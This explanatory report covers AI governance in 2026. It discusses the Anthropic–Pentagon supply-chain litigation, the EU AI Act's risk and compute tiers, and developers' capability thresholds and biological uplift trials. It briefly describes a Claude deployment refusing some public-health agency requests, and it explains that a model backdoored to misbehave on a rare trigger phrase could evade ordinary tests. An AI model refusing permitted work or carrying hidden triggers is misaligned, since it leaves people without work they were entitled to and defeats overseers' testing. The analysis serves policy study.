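Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. The Department could still stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misapplied section 3252. She reasoned that Congress was concerned with covert acts and that a supplier is not a saboteur for openly insisting on contract terms.

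Anthropic had to challenge the exclusion under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit. In April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

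On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Department's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

A model can refuse a task because of its training, so Katsas's worry applies even if Anthropic never interferes with a running system. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A refusal like that could be dangerous in combat. But testers can look for this defect in any company's model, and finding it is little evidence that the company is an adversary.

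On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress had explained which threats it meant. If refusing a contract term can get a supplier labelled a security risk, the rule could produce many false positives, since most software comes with terms of use.

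The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch. As of early December, the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling against the section 3252 label and the government-wide ban also stands.

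### Whether anyone can check a use limit on a classified system

Anthropic could not have known whether the Department was keeping to the two limits, because it can't see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the software can't block anything.

Even the prompts would reveal little about whether people check Claude's answers before the military acts on them. If an officer asks Claude to rank 50 buildings by how likely they are to hold weapons, the request looks the same whether three analysts will spend a day checking the list or a program will send it straight to a drone. Any human review happens outside the conversation, as it does at the bank that must have a person review its loan decisions.

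Anthropic could still ask how Claude was used, and one of its executives asked a company that supplies the Department with software about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later assured the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government identified no attempt to stop it. In his memo, Michael nevertheless treated the question as evidence of hostility. If a supplier can learn how its product is used only by asking, and officials may punish it for asking, it has no practical way to enforce its terms.

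### The strike on the school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, the day after Trump's order. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a military system from Palantir that uses AI to help find targets, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

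Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). That answer is plausible given what Anthropic can see. It also means Anthropic could not tell the public whether its model had contributed to one of the worst reported incidents of the war.

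These accounts don't establish that anyone broke Anthropic's limits. If a person approved the strike, it was not fully autonomous, even if that person relied on a bad recommendation. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many officers can review targets at once and they may have started weeks earlier. It would be more useful to know how long someone spent checking the school, but only the military could have recorded that.

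### What the two sides could have measured

Much of the argument was about trust, although several of the underlying claims were open to testing.

| Claim in dispute | What to measure | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons | Errors in identifying targets, compared with trained analysts | The Department, with Anthropic's help |
| Claude might refuse a lawful task in combat | Refusals in rehearsed missions, for each new version | The Department |
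| Anthropic might tamper with a future version | Unexplained changes in behaviour; records of who altered the model | Both |
| Officials might use Claude for mass surveillance | Number of Americans whose records each search covers | The Department or its inspector general |
| A person makes the final decision | Minutes spent on each target; share of recommendations rejected | The Department |

Tampering would be the hardest to rule out. If someone trained a model to misbehave only when its input contained one rare phrase, ordinary tests would probably miss the problem. The government's fear therefore has some technical basis. But it applies equally to OpenAI and xAI, and would justify inspecting every supplier's training records.

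Contract terms could make the two limits easier to check by replacing broad phrases with things an auditor can count. For instance, a clause could require a named officer to approve each target, or forbid searches covering more than a set number of Americans without a court order. An agency could evade the limit on searches by splitting one large search into many small ones, so the auditor would also need to add up related searches.

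To protect its secrets, the Department could keep the logs itself and let an inspector general or security-cleared auditors read a random sample. They could then tell Anthropic how many breaches they found without describing any operation. If they checked 300 randomly chosen uses and found no breaches, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all uses broke the rules. There could still be nearly 10,000 breaches in a million uses, so they would need to check a larger share of the riskiest kinds of use.

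Legislation could settle who decides how the Department may use AI models. If Congress banned a use, a contract allowing "any lawful use" would exclude it, and the Department couldn't avoid the ban by changing suppliers. Congress could also require evidence of covert interference before an official calls an American company a supply chain risk. Neither change would reveal how models are used on a classified network unless Congress also required logs of that use and gave someone outside the chain of command the right to read them.

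## The EU AI Act: sorting by purpose, then by computing power

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out which uses of AI are acceptable. It exempts military systems but covers most others sold or used in the EU, wherever their makers are based. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, when most AI products did one job. The proposal sorted products by what that job was. OpenAI released ChatGPT while legislators were still negotiating, and a product that could do almost any job fitted this scheme badly. Legislators added separate rules for the models underneath such products and sorted these models by capability, with the amount of computation used to train them as a proxy.

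In the Act's terms, a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is a provider, and an organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer.

### Prohibited and high-risk purposes

The Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring, inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, and building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. High-risk systems are the next tier down, and are legal but heavily regulated.

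A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. It names particular uses within each area. Under employment, it lists software meant to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

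The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) treat a system's intended purpose as important in deciding whether it is high-risk. The law firm Freshfields quotes the Act's definition of intended purpose, "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as shown in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The evidence is therefore mostly documents that the provider wrote.

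Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that puts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which includes using personal data to predict how well someone will work, so a tool that scores applicants would not qualify.

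The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and kept this registration, but it deleted two items from the form, including a short summary of the provider's reasons. The provider must still state which condition it relies on, but only an authority that requests the full assessment can now check the argument.

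A provider that doesn't qualify must manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

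### What applies in December 2026

Those high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

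| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; the Commission can fine model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children; a duty to mark synthetic content, for generators already on sale before August |
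| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Older systems have longer to comply. If a company starts selling a recruitment product in November 2027, it can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early, but few AI products go long without an update, so its value will depend largely on which changes regulators count as significant.

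The European Union also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" so that it no longer covers AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. It moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into the separate law on machines.

### A ban triggered by purpose or by missing safeguards

The bans that took effect on December 2 depend only on a system's purpose for deployers, but on either its purpose or its foreseeable results for providers. A provider may not sell a system whose purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also may not sell a system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless it has reasonable safeguards to prevent them.

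For example, a company might sell an image editor for fashion catalogues. If anyone can upload a colleague's photograph and get a realistic nude by asking in plain words, the company can't use the editor's advertised purpose as a defence. A regulator can test this by making a thousand such requests and counting the nudes that come back, and the result doesn't depend on how the company describes the product. The law sets no acceptable failure rate, so the regulator must still decide what rate is too high.

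### The tier for the most advanced models

The rules for general-purpose models apply to any model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain that developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

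Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is relative, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, notes that the models in the tier may change as the technology advances.

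Comparing every new model with the best ones would be slow, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

The developer can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Benchmark scores far below those of current leading models would help. The Commission can reject the argument, and the developer must meet the tier's duties while it waits for a decision.

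The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach in the EU market. It presumes that reach is high if at least 10,000 registered businesses there use the model. Six months after the designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment.

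If the 10^25 threshold no longer suits the technology, the Commission can change it or add other benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Parliament or member governments can veto. The Omnibus did not change the threshold. This fixed number is becoming a worse proxy for the relative definition. xAI's Colossus data centre, with its original 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak, would perform 10^25 operations in about three days. As such runs become routine, more models far from the frontier will cross the threshold, and more developers will have good grounds to contest the presumption.

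### Which models have crossed 10^25

Few developers publish their training compute, but outsiders can sometimes estimate it with the usual rule of thumb. Meta disclosed the necessary figures for Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

*6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP*

That is almost four times the threshold and matches the figure Meta gave. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without such details.

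By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above the threshold, and Tech Jacks Solutions still gave the figure as "30+" in 2026. The number must be higher by now. The current flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are almost certainly above the threshold, but it is hard for outsiders to estimate by how much.

Some strong models have stayed below the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and only 37 billion of its parameters are active for each token. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, although V3 scored close to leading models when it came out in December 2024. The Commission would have to designate a model like this to bring it into the tier.

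### Three ways to shortlist 400 applicants

Suppose it is 2028 and a company wants to narrow 400 job applicants down to ten. It could use a recruitment product or a general office agent. Both run on the same model, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

The developer classifies the model from its own computing records, notifies the Commission and carries out the required tests. It can do this without knowing that anyone will use the model for hiring. Many developers follow a voluntary code of practice, which does not include biased shortlists of job applicants among the four risks they must always assess. Those risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

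A small software firm sells the recruitment tool and advertises on its website that the tool ranks candidates. As the provider, the firm must classify the tool. The advertised ranking determines the classification, because ranking people is profiling, which rules out the exemption. A manager picks the final ten, but this doesn't change the classification. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes that decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for.

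The software firm may have fine-tuned the model on old job applications. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would normally take on the duties of a model developer only if it used more than a third of the original training compute, in this case about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A recruitment start-up is unlikely to use that much. The firm still needs a written agreement with the model's developer covering the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act.

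The agent is harder to classify. Without telling anyone, a recruiter gives it access to a mailbox and asks it to find the ten best applicants and invite them to interview. The agent's provider had to classify it before selling it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

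If the provider advertised the agent for any office task, the provider should therefore have treated it as high-risk. The recruiter's employer is then a deployer and must oversee the agent and keep its logs, even if none of the employer's managers knows about the shortlist.

If the provider consistently excluded hiring, the agent was not high-risk when sold. An employer that changes the purpose of such a system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must normally supply documentation and technical access, but the Omnibus waives this requirement if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to document an agent whose inner workings it can't see. Its lawyers might argue that typing one instruction doesn't change a system's intended purpose.

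| What needs classifying | Who must do it | Main evidence | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Training compute; capability tests if the developer contests the presumption | AI Office, part of the Commission |
| The recruitment product | The firm that sells it | Instructions, sales pages, technical documentation | National authority |
| The agent, as sold | Its provider | The same kinds of documents, and the uses they make foreseeable | AI Office if the same group made the model; otherwise a national authority |
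| The agent, as used for hiring | The employer | The recruiter's instruction and the agent's log | National authority |

A regulator can examine most of the evidence in the first three rows before anyone applies for a job. The evidence in the last row doesn't exist until the recruiter types the instruction, and no official has a reason to look for it until someone complains. A rejected applicant probably doesn't know that an agent read the application. EU data-protection rules already restrict important decisions made solely by a machine, but they are just as hard to enforce if nobody knows what happened.

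A complaint might also reach the wrong office. If a national authority suspects that the model's developer broke the rules with its own agent, it must ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

### Whether people can classify purposes reliably

In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft law. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and couldn't decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had assumed 5–15% for AI as a whole. Many of the doubtful cases involved employment, critical infrastructure, policing or product safety.

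That evidence is old and concerns a draft, and legislators have since settled the wording of the exemption. A count of doubtful cases also doesn't show whether two assessors would agree about the rest. A better test would be to give the same hundred product files to several lawyers and engineers, have them work independently, and measure how often they assigned the same class.

The Commission itself has had trouble explaining the categories. The Act required it to publish guidelines with examples by February 2026, but it didn't publish a draft until May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, but a company that departs from them will need to document good reasons.

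The draft should make both ordinary cases, like the recruitment product, and general-purpose systems easier to classify. But the Portuguese law firm PLMJ fairly criticizes it for blurring the line between a system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines separately. If a foreseeable use counts unless the provider excludes it, classification depends partly on what the system can do, and any good chatbot can rank CVs. Many providers will presumably respond by excluding all the Annex III uses in every document they publish. Regulators could easily check those documents, but would learn little from them about how customers use the systems.

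The line between a model and a system is also unclear, though the Act has separate rules for each. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that they define the boundary ambiguously and inconsistently. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, while a system adds other components, including an interface. Under that definition, a refusal to rank applicants belongs to the model if the developer trained it in, but to the system if a separate filter blocks the request. This affects who must fix a failure. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app over obscene output. The court held them at fault, rather than the underlying model's developer, because their components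 had led the model to produce the material.

### Agents and the objection to regulating artefacts

Some critics think the Act classifies the wrong thing, so better definitions wouldn't satisfy them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it governs artefacts (models and systems) and assumes companies can identify the risks before sale. An agent's risks depend more on where it works, which tools it can reach and what its user allows it to do. A customer who connects an agent to a new tool may greatly increase the risk without triggering any new duties under the Act.

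They give the example of a vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its purpose was the same in both places, so its classification by purpose would have been the same too. The losses were trivial, but an agent that pays suppliers or manages patients' appointments could also do well in one office and badly in another.

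The Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate has a related problem. The requirement makes sense for a system that reads X-rays, because testers can compare its answers with known diagnoses. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent allocating scarce housing aid must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and testers have no set of correct answers to compare its decisions with.

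Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, make a similar argument about control. A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent chooses how to pursue it, which may include recruiting other AI systems. The model's developer knows its common failures but not how customers will use it, and the user who sets the task may not know about those failures. Some risks arise only when products from several companies interact, so none of those companies could have warned the user.

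The Act's defenders can reasonably reply that its duties don't all stop at the sale. Providers of high-risk systems must keep managing risks and monitoring performance afterwards. Deployers must supervise the system where they use it, and an employer can see an agent's permissions far better than a regulator can. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on deployers' duties. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the draft guidelines already deal with agentic systems. Under the code of practice, model developers should test how a model behaves as part of an agent with tools, as well as how it answers single questions.

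This reply works well for an agent classified as high-risk. The Commission could strengthen it by explaining when an instruction changes a system's purpose and giving examples of how closely a deployer must watch an agent that sends emails or spends money. But the main deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Annex III covers only eight areas. An agent that deletes a company's accounts while tidying its files would usually fall outside those areas, however much damage it did. Guidelines can interpret Annex III but can't add to it. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas by delegated act, but adding a new area would require legislation.

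Supervision would also require people who can study agents in operation. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and operations staff, and that its senior technical posts paid $52,000 to $109,000. METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models mainly for risks from agents, had 30 staff for this testing alone and offered its technical staff $200,000 to $340,000.

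Employers could provide some of the missing evidence more cheaply by recording which agents can open applicants' files and what instructions those agents receive. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but the recruiter's agent may not have been sold as a high-risk system.

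## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The EU decides which general-purpose models face its strictest rules mainly by how much computation developers used to train them. Developers can test what a model does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that describes dangerous abilities and sets out how the company will respond if one of its models acquires them.

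A framework starts with a threat model, a specific way that AI could help cause a catastrophe. For example, someone with a biology degree but no weapons experience might follow a chatbot's advice to grow and release a dangerous virus. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that threat becomes plausible. Its staff test each new model for signs of the ability, and senior people judge whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block certain questions and stronger security against model theft.

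Someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold because no test measures this directly. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon and count how many succeed, so they set safer tasks and argue about what the results mean. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

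### Three sets of thresholds

OpenAI checks whether a model's dangerous abilities are High or Critical (Forecasting AI Futures, *AI and Biological Risk*). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table compares the main thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's current framework.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
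|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Can "significantly help" people "with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known weapons; higher threshold: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for new ones | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat; Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale |
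| Cyberattack | None | High: includes automating the "discovery and exploitation" of important flaws | Uplift that brings "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| AI research | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or brings "double the rate of progress" | High: is worth a capable mid-career assistant to every researcher; Critical: fully automates research, or makes progress about five times as fast as in 2024 | Can fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google, or substantially accelerates progress |

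The companies could therefore reach different conclusions from the same facts. If AI doubled the pace of research at all three, it could meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's Critical level.

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, even though its best-known restriction on access was to withhold Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this omission odd but accepts that there is an argument for it, which is that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough.

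Many of the thresholds describe more than the model. Anthropic's first biological threshold specifies a kind of user (someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree), a use (making and deploying a weapon) and a scale of harm. The user is hypothetical, and nobody checks whether real customers have such a degree. The developer assesses what such a person could do with the model and, if the risk is serious enough, restricts everyone except the customers it has vetted. The choice of hypothetical user matters a lot because a model that explains basic laboratory technique well may help a student greatly and a professor hardly at all. It could therefore cross a threshold for novices and fall far short of one for experts.

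Uplift also depends on what the person would have used instead. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with each release. If developers compared each model only with the previous one, six releases in a row could each raise a novice's chance of success by a fifth, and together nearly triple it, without any single release looking alarming.

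### How Anthropic's policy has changed since 2023

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which resemble laboratory biosafety levels. It called for Anthropic to use 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation, meaning drawing out the model's full ability, and to keep a sixfold buffer between its test thresholds and dangerous capabilities.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both numbers because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The same version of its framework added a threshold for AI research and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, or to a fourfold growth in effective compute.

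Anthropic changed the policy again on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. After the change, those safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic reasoned that novices were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the public model than by stealing a copy. That is plausible, but the timing was bad because the policy is supposed to bind the company when a release is imminent.

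The biggest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow if other developers don't. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors with such models have made a strong case for safety that it has not yet matched.

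By July, Anthropic had revised the text four more times. It changed the AI research threshold in April and July, and the one for new biological weapons in May. Mowshowitz now takes such thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects a developer to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is clearly dangerous without crossing one. He thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions this way. But thresholds used this way do little to help outsiders predict what a company will do.

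### From question sets to laboratory trials

Biology has the most developed series of tests, ranging from cheap ones that reveal little about real attacks to expensive ones that reveal more.

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one that the company uses for its first biological threshold is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. When the test was introduced in 2025, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. A model that does badly probably can't guide a novice through an experiment, but one that does well might still be little use to someone who doesn't know which question to ask or can't hold a pipette steady. Question sets can therefore show that a weak model is below the threshold but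 not that a strong one has crossed it, so they become less useful as models improve.

The next step is to have experts work with the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours on difficult scientific tasks, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Thirteen of the 16 people on the bacteriophage task and 14 of the 16 on the rare earths task thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos would take 15 working days (120 hours, at eight hours a day), compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

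Yet no report in these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and running computations but misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The time savings are also based on the opinions of participants and graders, since the quoted results include no comparison group working without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached the threshold for new weapons, but he asks what score would have shown that it had. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

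#### The Claude Opus 4 trial

An uplift trial adds a comparison group. Anthropic described one in its May 2025 system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Graders scored the plans against a detailed list of what a working plan would need.

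The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. The Opus 4 average was about 2.5 times the internet-only average. Anthropic gave a margin of ±13 percentage points for each of these two averages. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12).

A good plan is also only part of an attack. A participant can copy a correct temperature from Claude's answer into a document, but the experiment can still fail because of contamination, a faulty freezer or clumsy handling. A plan with nine of its ten essential steps correct might score 90% even though it would never work.

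#### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on five tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic code. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed a core set of the tasks.

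Only four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

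This is better evidence about real attacks than a score for a written plan, and it is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. But so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. With groups of that size and a base rate of 6.6%, a standard calculation shows that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the AI group's rate reached about 22%, more than three times as high. The range for a typical task includes both no benefit and more than a doubling. The newest models are also much stronger, and because a trial takes months to run and publish, developers will always have replaced the models it tested by the time the results appear.

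### Why "could not rule out" became a ground for decision

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution nine months before Hong and colleagues published. It had ruled out that earlier models had crossed the biological threshold, but it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it hadn't concluded that the model had crossed it. The safeguards include filters on dangerous questions, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways round the filters, and stronger security for the model's weights.

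That followed from the 2024 policy, which required staff to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. If the evidence was unclear, they couldn't show it. The rule makes sense when a missed danger would cost far more than an unnecessary safeguard:

*add safeguards if: chance that the model is over the threshold × harm the safeguards would prevent > cost of the safeguards*

In a hypothetical example, if there is a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold, and safeguards would prevent $5 billion of expected harm if it is, they are worth adding at any cost below $500 million. Waiting until the chance exceeded 50% would be a mistake. The cost includes the burden on honest users, such as a biology student whose question about influenza triggers a filter.

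By September 2026 Anthropic was more definite. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon but fell short of the higher threshold for new ones.

This approach becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model gets top marks on a question set, the developer can't rule out danger for any of them, including those that would be no help in a laboratory. Safeguards then become permanent, which may be the right result, but the tests no longer affect the decision.

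Anthropic has been less cautious about AI research. Its current policy treats that threshold as crossed only if the company determines that it has been. SiliconANGLE reported that in August 2026 Anthropic determined that the threshold had not been crossed, but was less confident than before because its best internal tests no longer distinguished between strong models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Under the reasoning Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, that plausibility would have been enough to apply safeguards.

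### Anthropic's November 2026 finding on AI research

Developers worry about AI that speeds up AI research because it could bring every other danger sooner, before anyone has prepared. Anthropic's policy gives two ways to cross the threshold for this capability. One is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost.

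The second concerns the speed of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, meaning twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

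Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies a model's effective scale by nine. A year at twice the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling each researcher's output might speed up progress by much less, because researchers would still need chips to test their extra ideas.

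In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress declined, so that the overall pace stayed constant.

#### What METR measured

METR, the private testing organisation, had staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one. METR compared how fast the index rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024.

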